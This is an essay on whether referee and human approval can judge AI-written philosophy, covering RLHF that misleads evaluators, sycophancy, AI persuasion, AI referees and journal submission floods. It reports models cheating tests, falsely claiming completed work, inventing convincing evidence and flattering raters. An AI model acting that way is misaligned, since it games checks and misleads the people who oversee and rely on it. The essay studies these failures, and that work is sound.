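Bowkis and colleagues analyze this problem for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They call a task *crisp* if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost everyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though few could define what makes it show one. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is one where human judgment is also systematically flawed.

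The luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light waves, is a historical example of flawed expert judgment. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Much of philosophy is probably also accepted without good evidence, and philosophers seldom have experiments like Michelson and Morley's to correct them, so a mistake that experts approve of can last a long time.

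When developers train a system on reviewers' flawed verdicts, the system loses reward for the mistakes reviewers notice but not for the ones they miss. Training removes the noticeable mistakes, and later reviewers will tend to miss the rest because they have the same blind spots. The system can make fewer mistakes overall even as reviewers miss a growing share of those that remain. A reviewer's failure to find mistakes then becomes weaker evidence that the work has none.

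Human philosophers also write for approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think that AI-generated research is under more pressure to win it. They give other reasons why its errors may be harder to spot, including that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't. An AI agent might name an evaluation file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not look for it. Similarly, a language model can write an expert account of Kant and still invent quotations from him. People who write well about Kant rarely do this, so a referee who admires a paper's account of him may not check its quotations.

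Copies of a model share their weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If fifty essays by copies of one model reach the same conclusion, a reader may mistake them for a consensus, when they are closer to one author's opinion repeated fifty times. More speculatively, AI systems might one day argue with concepts that no human can follow, and reviewers would then be unable to find the errors.

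The evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite about current models covers only errors that people caught. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. To count errors that nobody noticed, researchers need a task with an answer key that they can keep from the reviewers.

### What an approval is worth

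Suppose 10% of the papers a reviewer reads are good, and the reviewer approves 80% of the good ones. How likely an approved paper is to be good then depends on the reviewer's false-positive rate, the share of bad papers the reviewer approves. At a rate of 10%, the reviewer approves 80 good papers and 90 bad ones out of every 1,000, so 47% of approved papers are good. At a rate of 34%, the reviewer approves 80 good papers and 306 bad ones, so only 21% are good.

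A reviewer can approve a larger share of bad papers without becoming less careful. Suppose the reviewer approves 5% of bad papers whose flaw is obvious and 55% of those whose flaw is well hidden. If 90% of bad papers have an obvious flaw, the reviewer approves 10% of bad papers overall. If the share with an obvious flaw falls to 42%, the reviewer approves 34%, and papers with hidden flaws make up 94% of the bad papers approved, up from 55%.

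The obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. The table shows how much that would help if the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first and made mistakes independently.

| Papers that are good | False-positive rate | Good after one approval | Good after two independent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 10% | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| 1% | 10% | 7% | 39% |
| 1% | 34% | 2% | 5% |

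Two approvals at the higher false-positive rate are weaker evidence than one at the lower rate. Even this overstates the value of the second approval, because reviewers who trained in the same tradition are likely to miss the same flaws. If the second reviewer approves everything the first one does, the second approval adds no evidence.

The lower rows show what happens if a journal receives many AI-written papers that take little effort to produce and most of them are bad. Optimization could also improve the papers. At a false-positive rate of 34%, about 27% of papers would have to be good for a paper with one approval to be as likely to be good as such a paper was at the start.

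### Training on human feedback

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this problem, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Both tasks have correct answers, so the researchers could check the human evaluators' verdicts.

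The evaluators for the reading questions were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False-positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
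| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. It also defended wrong answers consistently, whereas the original model sometimes argued for one answer but ended up supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its faulty programs often passed the few tests the students wrote, even when they failed most of the official ones. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's and still made more mistakes in judging them. Models rewarded for correctness itself misled people far less.

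Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they couldn't determine whether an answer was right. The answering model received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward increase while accuracy fell.

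They conclude that the effects originally reported are probably much too large. But they didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other reading experiment, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions given to the model were incomplete. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

Their criticism makes the 2024 results poor evidence about well-run training on reading questions, but it may make them more relevant to philosophy. The answering model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it. This is a flaw in an experiment where the full passage is available, but it is roughly the normal situation for a question like whether numbers exist. Even then, a model won't necessarily learn to mislead. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model incomplete passages, it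 learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as it had in the original experiment. The rise of 24 percentage points in the arithmetic above matches the largest increase that Wen and colleagues measured, so it is best treated as an illustration, not an estimate for philosophy.

### Flattery

People who can't check an answer may reward it for agreeing with them. AI researchers call a model's tendency to exploit this *sycophancy*. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues on human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing for these preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

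*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies in which participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of other answers. They also considered the sycophantic model more capable and more moral. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly found that users gave an AI with an objective manner a lower average rating for respect (3.66) than a strongly sycophantic one (4.47). But the ordinary version of the model, which was not instructed to be objective or sycophantic, received the highest average ratings for satisfaction and trust.

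*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Evaluators' ratings of quality rose as responses went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell once responses became openly sycophantic. Optimizing for these ratings would therefore discourage crude flattery but favor mild flattery, which is harder to distinguish from courtesy.

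These participants were ordinary users discussing everyday matters, and philosophers may be harder to flatter. But flattery in a philosophy paper would be less obvious than a compliment. An author could adopt the reviewer's favourite framework, call the reviewer's standard objection deep before answering it, or reach a conclusion the reviewer already holds. Anonymous review helps only a little, because a system trained on many verdicts from one community can learn what its members tend to believe without knowing who will review a given paper. It could also write a utilitarian essay for utilitarians and a Kantian one for Kantians, and win approval for both.

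### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The experts competed with the AI to persuade ordinary online participants, so the study doesn't show that AI can persuade experts.

Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. In the first experiment, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place made no statistically significant difference.

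AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. The limit reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

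The finding that more claims are more persuasive fits the stratagem of publishing forty arguments and waiting for critics to tire. Hackenburg and colleagues can't explain the finding, but they suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A philosopher with a week to read a paper is in a better position to judge its arguments than someone in a 14-minute chat, but a philosopher with thirty papers to grade may not be.

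Most of the persuasion also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who collects experts' verdicts right after they read a paper would therefore reward some conviction that won't last. Opinions about policy aren't the same as verdicts on arguments, but it would be worth asking philosophers months later whether they still admire a paper they approved.

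### Philosophers as judges

Studies of philosophers' judgments cast some doubt on how much expertise helps. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their verdicts. In one case, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. In another, the person can save them by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. The order affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

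In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues or said they already had a stable opinion.

Both studies tested intuitions about cases, and philosophers may be much better at assessing arguments. But many arguments in ethics rest on such intuitions, and the author chooses the order of the cases. An AI system rewarded for approval could learn which order is most persuasive, even if no one asked it to.

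Philosophers are better at catching mistakes they have seen before. A specialist in ethics will recognize the egoist's motte and bailey. A Kant scholar will probably notice if a paper attributes to Kant a view he rejected. In the persuasion study, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so knowledge seems to help a little even outside philosophy. Expertise doesn't remove biases that experts share with everyone else, and it may not help against a type of error that no human author has made.

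Expertise also helps people recognize an author, though less than one might expect. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt cite an experiment published in 2023 in which Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-3, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. The experimenters asked Dennett and the model ten questions, then asked people to pick Dennett's answer to each from a set of five, four of them written by the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the experimenters had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

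Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance, so some familiarity with philosophy evidently helped but specialist knowledge of Dennett added little. The test measured resemblance to Dennett rather than quality. A model can sound like Dennett while saying something he would have considered silly, and a reader who trusts Dennett may then trust the model more than they should.

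Eva and colleagues think journals should judge AI-written papers on their excellence, not on who wrote them. They would require a human sponsor to check each paper first and limit the number of AI submissions. The sponsor's check is another approval, so it helps only if the sponsor and the referees have different blind spots. The limit may be more useful, because it reduces the number of attempts to get past the same referees.

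### Blind ratings

The most direct evidence on how philosophers rate AI philosophy comes from a small study in China, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye et al., 2025). It recruited 16 philosophy students and scholars in 2023 and followed most of them for three years. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish AI from humans. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a then-current OpenAI model answered all the questions. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria they had designed together, without knowing who had written each answer.

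| Year | Model | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, the AI scored higher on every criterion. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews the same year, participants were more doubtful than before that AI could do real philosophy. One complained that the AI always works within a given framework and never questions it.

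Meng and colleagues suggest that the criteria may leave out what philosophers value most, such as the willingness to question premises. The participants may also have underestimated the AI when they knew the subject well. Or the professors may not have tried very hard, since participants received only 40 yuan a year, about six dollars. The sample was also tiny, several of the raters were undergraduates or master's students when the study began, and the paper reports no significance tests.

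OpenAI trained these models partly on human feedback, so higher ratings could mean that the philosophy improved or that the models became better at producing what people rate highly. Even a large and careful version of this study would not distinguish between these two explanations.

Blind rating is still better than rating with the source disclosed. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked people to judge justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guess whether a human or an AI had written them. People agreed less with justifications they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right. They did not generally prefer the human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they preferred the AI's.

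Even with the author's name hidden, participants guessed the source correctly more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Cues such as length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced both their guesses and their agreement. A model trained on these judgments could therefore gain approval by adding a few typos and first-person pronouns.

### Public tests of AI philosophy

Jacob Pfau proposed a tougher test in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. Three judges, all with philosophy degrees or studying for one, would each read short summaries of one original AI-generated idea and three ideas they didn't know from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They would rank the four by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI would pass if at least two judges ranked its idea third or higher.

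Pfau changed the plan after a trader pointed out that whoever chose the encyclopedia ideas could pick dull ones. Each judge would now choose and summarize the encyclopedia ideas for the next judge. Pfau would still pick the AI's ideas to give it the best chance, so the test would show what a model can produce with human selection, not what it usually produces.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds. If all three judges ranked the ideas at random, the AI would pass 84% of the time. By one trader's formula, an AI idea that beat a typical encyclopedia idea only a quarter of the time would still pass about 62% of the time. A pass would therefore be weak evidence that AI can produce philosophy worthy of the encyclopedia, while a failure would be fairly strong evidence that it can't yet impress even moderately trained readers. In December 2025, when Pfau was preparing instructions for the judges,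 traders put the chance of a pass at 16%.

The first AI Philosophy Competition will have more experienced judges, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organizing it, and Forethought is funding it. Entrants can submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI must have written most of each essay, though entrants may guide it. The competition offers $6,000 for the three best essays and another $5,000 for creative methods. The organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

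A strong winner would show that at least one AI-written essay can impress distinguished philosophers who know that AI wrote it. It would be much weaker evidence about the average AI essay. An entrant can generate thousands of drafts and submit the three that seem most impressive, and the committee then picks the best of all the submissions. Both steps are best-of-*n* selection, so the winning essay is likely to be somewhat worse than it looks.

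Entrants must also explain how they produced each essay, and these explanations may be more informative than the ranking. If a winner wrote three essays and submitted all of them, the committee's praise would be good evidence about the method. If the winner discarded 5,000 drafts, it would be worth asking philosophers outside the committee to look for the flaw the judges missed.

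## Referee approval and the direction of professional philosophy

Philosophers competed for expert approval long before anyone trained language models to get it. Competition for journal space optimizes for approval much more slowly than training a model does, but it has run for several generations. It may therefore show where steady pressure towards approval leads a whole field, although there is no philosophy profession without referees to compare it with.

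### What referees can check

The leading general journals have mostly reported accepting fewer than 10% of submissions, and some fewer than 5%. Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of *Ethics*, reports in a comment on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that his journal received 378 submissions in the first half of 2026 (under *Utilitas Pausing Submissions, Bringing on More Editors*, 2026). If it gets 760 in the whole year and prints 24 articles, it will accept about 3%.

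Hiring committees often have too many applicants to read everyone's work, so they decide whom to consider further partly by the number of publications and the journals they appeared in. The pressure to publish also extends beyond English-speaking countries. Another commenter on the post says that twenty years ago a European could become a professor with no publications in English, which is hardly possible now.

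Low acceptance rates make publishing partly a matter of luck, which rewards people for submitting more papers. Suppose a careful paper takes a year and has a 10% chance of acceptance at a given journal, while a hurried one takes four months and has a 4% chance. Someone who writes three hurried papers a year can expect 0.12 acceptances on first submission, compared with 0.10 for someone who writes one careful paper.

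Editors usually choose referees who have published on a paper's topic, because they can best tell whether the argument works. This mostly excludes philosophers who think the topic is pointless, because they don't write about it. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* says that many reviewers barely read the paper and often just promote their own conception of what philosophy papers should look like.

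Peer review favours replies to existing papers, because a referee can check in an afternoon whether a counterexample refutes a published principle, but it may take decades to find out whether the principle matters. If each paper in a debate leads on average to more than one publishable reply, the debate keeps growing even if no one outside it cares about the answer.

### Chmess

In *Higher-Order Truths about Chmess* (2006), Daniel Dennett imagines chmess, a game just like chess except that the king can move two squares instead of one. People could discover as many truths about chmess as about chess by reasoning alone. One person could publish a proof, another could find a flaw in it, and a third could repair it. Their papers might all be correct and ingenious even though hardly anyone plays chmess.

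Dennett thinks some philosophical research is like this. He suggests testing whether anybody outside academic philosophy can be brought to care about the answer, and whether undergraduates new to the subject can see the point. If they can't, he thinks researchers should consider whether they have joined a group of experts who merely keep one another busy.

Philip Kitcher's *Philosophy Inside Out* (2011) imagines a country where the leading musicians devote themselves to ever harder finger exercises. They admire one another's technique and look down on people who still play sonatas, while the public loses interest. Kitcher follows the American pragmatist John Dewey in thinking that philosophy should address the problems of its time. He would put questions about how to live and organize society at the centre, and move much of what the profession considers its core, such as metaphysics, to the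 edge. Technical work would still have a place if it helps with those questions.

In *Empty Ideas* (2014), Peter Unger says he thinks that most of what mainstream analytic philosophy has offered since the middle of the 20th century is *concretely empty*. An idea is concretely empty if, roughly, its truth makes no difference to what concrete things are like. For example, philosophers argue about whether a statue and the clay it is made of are one object or two, but every particle is in the same place either way.

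Unger's standard seems too strict, since pure mathematics doesn't describe particular concrete things either and isn't worthless. Dennett's tests are more practical, but outside interest is only a proxy. Astrology easily attracts it, and technical work on the foundations of mathematics would probably have failed that test in 1900. Still, if Dennett is right about even a few debates, the usual signs of quality won't reveal it, because a literature on chmess can be coherent, survive objections and win the approval of every chmess expert.

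### After Gettier

Critics often cite the literature that followed Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). In one of Gettier's examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

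Gettier's paper is three pages long. According to a story philosophers often tell, he wrote it because he needed a publication to get tenure, and he published very little afterwards. If the story is true, pressure to publish led to one of the most discussed papers of the twentieth century.

Other philosophers then spent decades looking for a better definition. The first repair, a ban on false assumptions, had difficulty with the case of the driver among the fake barns. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that the fact must cause the belief. That doesn't solve the driver case, because a real barn did cause the driver's belief, and it is hard to apply to mathematics, since numbers don't seem to cause anything. Robert Nozick (1981) required, roughly, that the person wouldn't have held the belief if it had been false.

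Saul Kripke objected to Nozick's condition with another barn example. Suppose the locals can build fake barns of any colour except red, and the driver is looking at the one real barn, which is red. If it had not been a red barn, he wouldn't have believed it was one, because no fake is red. But if it had not been a barn, it might have been a white fake, and he would still have believed it was a barn. On Nozick's condition, he can therefore know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

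Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that this kind of search would keep failing. If a false belief can meet a theory's extra conditions, a critic can start with such a belief and add a coincidence that makes it true. Timothy Williamson concluded in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that philosophers should stop trying to define knowledge and instead use it to explain other things. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a quarter still favoured justified true belief, and most of the others favoured either a different analysis or no analysis.

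The search did produce useful tools. Goldman later developed *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Nozick's condition proved useful for thinking about legal evidence. Suppose a bus has hit a pedestrian, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 80% of the buses in town. Courts hesitate to hold a company liable on such evidence, though they might accept a witness who is right 80% of the time. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain the difference by noting that the witness would probably have said something else if another company's bus had been involved, whereas the percentage would have been the same.

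Gettier cases also led to experiments. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people from different cultures judged the cases differently. If the finding had held up, it would have made the debate look parochial. But a larger study by Edouard Machery and colleagues (2017) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all judged that some justified true beliefs were not knowledge.

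Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that a correct definition of knowledge wouldn't help anyone inquire into anything. A person deciding what to believe can check whether the evidence is good, but can't check separately whether a well-supported belief is true only by luck, so the definition would give that person no new advice. The legal example shows that a definition can matter more when people judge someone else's evidence.

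The search for a definition without exceptions looks a lot like chmess, but some failed attempts became tools that people use elsewhere. Those tools came from a small part of the literature. The field probably didn't need every repair and counterexample to get them, but referees couldn't have known which ones it needed.

### Selection for publishable work

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) how research can get worse without anyone cheating. They simulated 100 laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into each study. In its basic form, the model repeats five steps:

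1. Each laboratory may start a study. The more effort it puts into its studies, the less often it can start one.
2. It tests a hypothesis. Only 10% of hypotheses are true.
3. It gets a positive result for 80% of the true hypotheses it tests. It also gets positive results for some false ones, and more often if it makes little effort.
4. It publishes its positive results and earns credit for each. Negative results earn nothing.
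5. An old laboratory closes. A laboratory with a lot of credit founds a new one, which copies its methods with small random changes.

The table uses the model's formulas to compare two laboratories over 100 rounds, one at the starting level of effort (75 on a scale from 1 to 100) and one at the lowest level.

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
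|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, so it founds more new laboratories, and average effort falls over time. Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies and heavily penalized those whose findings failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. They also reviewed about 60 years of behavioural science and found that studies had not become better at detecting real effects, despite repeated calls for improvement.

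The model's account of inheritance fits philosophy well because philosophers who publish and get jobs teach their students how to choose topics and write papers that referees accept.

Other assumptions of the model fit philosophy badly. Laboratories in the model publish every positive result, whereas philosophy journals reject most submissions. In the model, a refutation earns nothing unless someone repeats a published study, but philosophers build careers on refutations, so they have good reason to attack one another's mistakes. Philosophy also has no measured false-positive rate, because nobody can count the false theses.

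The most important difference is what referees can see. A laboratory can be careless in ways that don't show in its paper, such as trying several analyses and reporting one. A philosophical argument is mostly on the page, so a referee can check its steps. But a referee can't easily see whether the author spent a year looking for a question worth answering or took the next open problem in a familiar debate. If care in choosing a question replaces effort in the model, selection would leave philosophers rigorous but make them less careful about what they work on. Dennett and Kitcher complain about this, though nobody seems to have tested whether selection is the cause.

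### The case for real progress

Daniel Stoljar argues in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that the field looks stuck partly because people give new problems old names. Philosophers still discuss "the mind-body problem", but the problem they debate today isn't the one that troubled Descartes. When philosophers solve a problem, a successor on the same topic takes its place, so an observer who looks only at the topic sees no change. Stoljar defends only a "reasonable optimism", the view that philosophers have answered a fair number of the big questions.

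Williamson thinks that philosophers knew much more about truth and possibility in 2004 than in 1964, largely because of technical work that outsiders would find dry. In later work he compares some philosophy to model-building in science. An economist doesn't throw out a useful model just because it has exceptions, and on this view philosophers overlook some of their own progress because they expect universal laws.

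Some of the best evidence for the defence comes from work that once seemed to have no practical use. In the 1950s, the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior developed a logic of past and future tenses, partly to study ancient arguments about fate. In 1977, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli used temporal logic to state how programs should behave over time, for example that every request eventually gets a response. Engineers now use descendants of this logic to find faults in chip designs. Prior's work would probably have failed Dennett's test in 1960, because few people outside philosophy and logic cared whether statements about tomorrow are already true.

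But Prior's success doesn't show how often such work proves useful, because people remember the logic that ended up in chip design and forget the rest. It also doesn't justify a long series of replies, since Pnueli needed Prior's logic, not a large literature about it. Work on a foundational puzzle should eventually produce tools for people who don't care about the puzzle, while only the participants will use the results of a self-generated one. Unfortunately, this test works best in hindsight, and a referee has to decide before knowing who will use the work.

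Citations roughly show who uses whose work. Eugenio Petrovich (2018) classified the purposes of citations in 60 papers that leading analytic journals published between 1950 and 2009. He found that philosophers had begun to build on earlier results, which supports the optimists, but that agreement had not grown as well. He explains this pattern by the field's division into specialties, but we would also expect it if groups of specialists were approving one another's work.

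Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2018) found that 97% of citations in a sample from elite English-language philosophy journals were to works first written in English, and that 96% of the journals' editorial board members worked in mostly English-speaking countries. The group whose approval counts is therefore narrow, though its questions may still be worthwhile. Mahdi Khelfaoui and colleagues (2021) found that scientists do cite philosophy of science, although such citations are a tiny part of the scientific literature.

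None of these studies measures importance. Referees often ask authors to cite more of the literature, so citation counts partly reflect the referee approval that critics distrust.

### Cheap text

Until recently, writing a paper that looked competent took weeks or months, which limited how many anyone could submit. Language models have largely removed that limit.

The most detailed figures come from management research. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* describes a study that the editors of *Organization Science* published in April 2026. They ran an AI detector on 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews. Submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while writing quality had declined. The journal rejected most of these papers, many at the first screening. Manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal.

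"Writing quality" here largely means readability. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that submissions in January 2026 were 1.28 standard deviations less readable than in January 2021, and that papers with higher AI scores tended to be less readable (a correlation of −0.4). The readability formula uses only word and sentence length, so Kant's prose would score poorly. AI-heavy papers also hedged less and were more specific, which most editors would welcome. The rejections are better evidence than readability that the papers were worse, unless reviewers rejected some of them because they sounded like AI.

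If a journal that used to accept 5% of submissions receives 42% more of them and publishes the same number of articles, its acceptance rate falls to 3.5%. Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, doesn't blame young researchers for producing more papers if universities reward them for it. He notes that many public universities promote people by publication counts to avoid biased judgments of quality.

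Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an open-source AI-text detector on papers from two well-respected journals and two large preprint archives. He set it to have a 1% false alarm rate on papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all older than ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 12%. But the title overstates the finding, since he counted any text that seemed to have gone through an AI model, including human writing that a model had polished. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) adds that the figure depends on the choice of detector and threshold.

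The AI papers that editors have noticed are mostly bad. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Kenny Easwaran says that as an editor he has suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written, and that only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He says about half of them argue that AI can't be a knower. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as an editor and as a referee, says they typically go on for pages saying very little, so he can recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*. The journal received a "double-digit number" of apparently machine-generated papers that made little sense, often with false university affiliations, and he suspected that somebody was testing its defences.

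These editors can describe only the AI papers they recognized. They would have missed any that read like competent human work, and Noichl's figure suggests that editors do miss some. People also disagree about individual cases. The Daily Nous post that Easwaran and Greco were commenting on describes a referee who became convinced within about 20 minutes that AI had written most of a submission. The editor was less sure, and the referee had to write comments for an author who might not have written the paper.

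Disclosure rules don't seem to solve this. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that *Ethics* doesn't accept AI tools as authors and may ban people who break its rules from submitting or reviewing. But Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* describes a study of more than a million papers, from all fields, in which suspected AI text was about equally common in journals with and without AI policies. Most of the suspected papers included no disclosure of AI use. Disclosing it can prejudice readers against a paper, and hiding it seldom carries much risk.

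AI has added work to a journal system that was already short of editors and referees. *Utilitas*, a journal about utilitarianism, paused submissions around 1 July 2026. Its stated reasons were a backlog and a gap between editorial teams. One of its editors, Christopher Woodard, was stepping down and mentioned the difficulty of combining editing with growing academic duties. Portmore says that *Ethics* has received a few obvious AI papers this year, and other commenters attribute the general rise in submissions to graduate students and to authors outside the English-speaking world. Daily Nous reported that the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* paused submissions in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, to catch up on copyediting and publication.

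### AI referees

Overworked referees can use AI too. The editors of *Organization Science* found some AI use in more than 30% of reviews. These reviews were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. The editors concluded that AI writing makes feedback harder to act on.

The evidence from philosophy is still anecdotal. In April 2026, Daily Nous published a PhD student's account of having a paper rejected by a well-known journal. One referee recommended rejection, and the other sent a detailed and generally positive report that the student came to believe was AI-written. In the comments, the philosopher Daniel Weltman said he was 95% sure that he had received one AI-written report.

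Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.6 an early draft that lacked a section on a major literature. The model missed the gap, raised a couple of trivial worries and called the paper publishable with minor revisions. One draft is weak evidence, but if AI referees are often this lenient, using them would raise the false-positive rate while easily produced text increases the number of bad papers.

Oxford Academic prohibits referees from uploading manuscripts to AI tools. Elsevier also forbids them to polish their reports with AI, but Taylor & Francis allows AI help with the language. In the comments, the philosopher Brian Weatherson suggests that average review quality could fall if journals allowed AI, even if it improved some reviews, because too many referees would go from checking their work with AI to letting it do the work for them. A commenter who uses the name R.R. Urmason replies that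 a ban mainly stops conscientious referees from using AI to double-check their work, because it won't stop lazy ones.

### Is human authorship evidence of quality?

In July 2026, Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject AI-written papers because human authorship is evidence of quality. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the argument at length. Readers have too little time and expertise to assess every paper on its merits, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention. Experts choose their words with a sensitivity they may not fully understand themselves, while someone who approves a model's draft easily lets an approximate word pass. Expert authorship is therefore a reason to take a text more seriously, even if a model could have produced the same words. Schwitzgebel doesn't reject every use of AI in philosophy.

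A commenter who had experimented with Claude says they used to assume that a difficult passage by a human made sense and would reward the effort of reading it, but they no longer had that confidence when the passage was by a model.

Dale Miller objects that human authorship helps him judge an unpublished paper he finds online, but that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. This would be right if referees never approved a bad paper. But suppose 10% of the human papers sent to a journal are good and only 1% of the AI papers are. Even if referees approve 80% of good papers and only 1% of bad ones, an approved human paper has a 90% chance of being good, compared with 45% for an approved AI paper.

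So referee approval doesn't make authorship irrelevant, as long as the human papers are better to begin with. Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models is the premise most likely to stop being true. Greco hasn't yet seen a good paper that looked AI-written, but he would be uncomfortable rejecting one for that reason. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Bloom argues that if experts compared two versions of a paper blind and preferred the one written with AI help, refusing such help would be bad scholarship, much like deliberately using the second-best statistical test.

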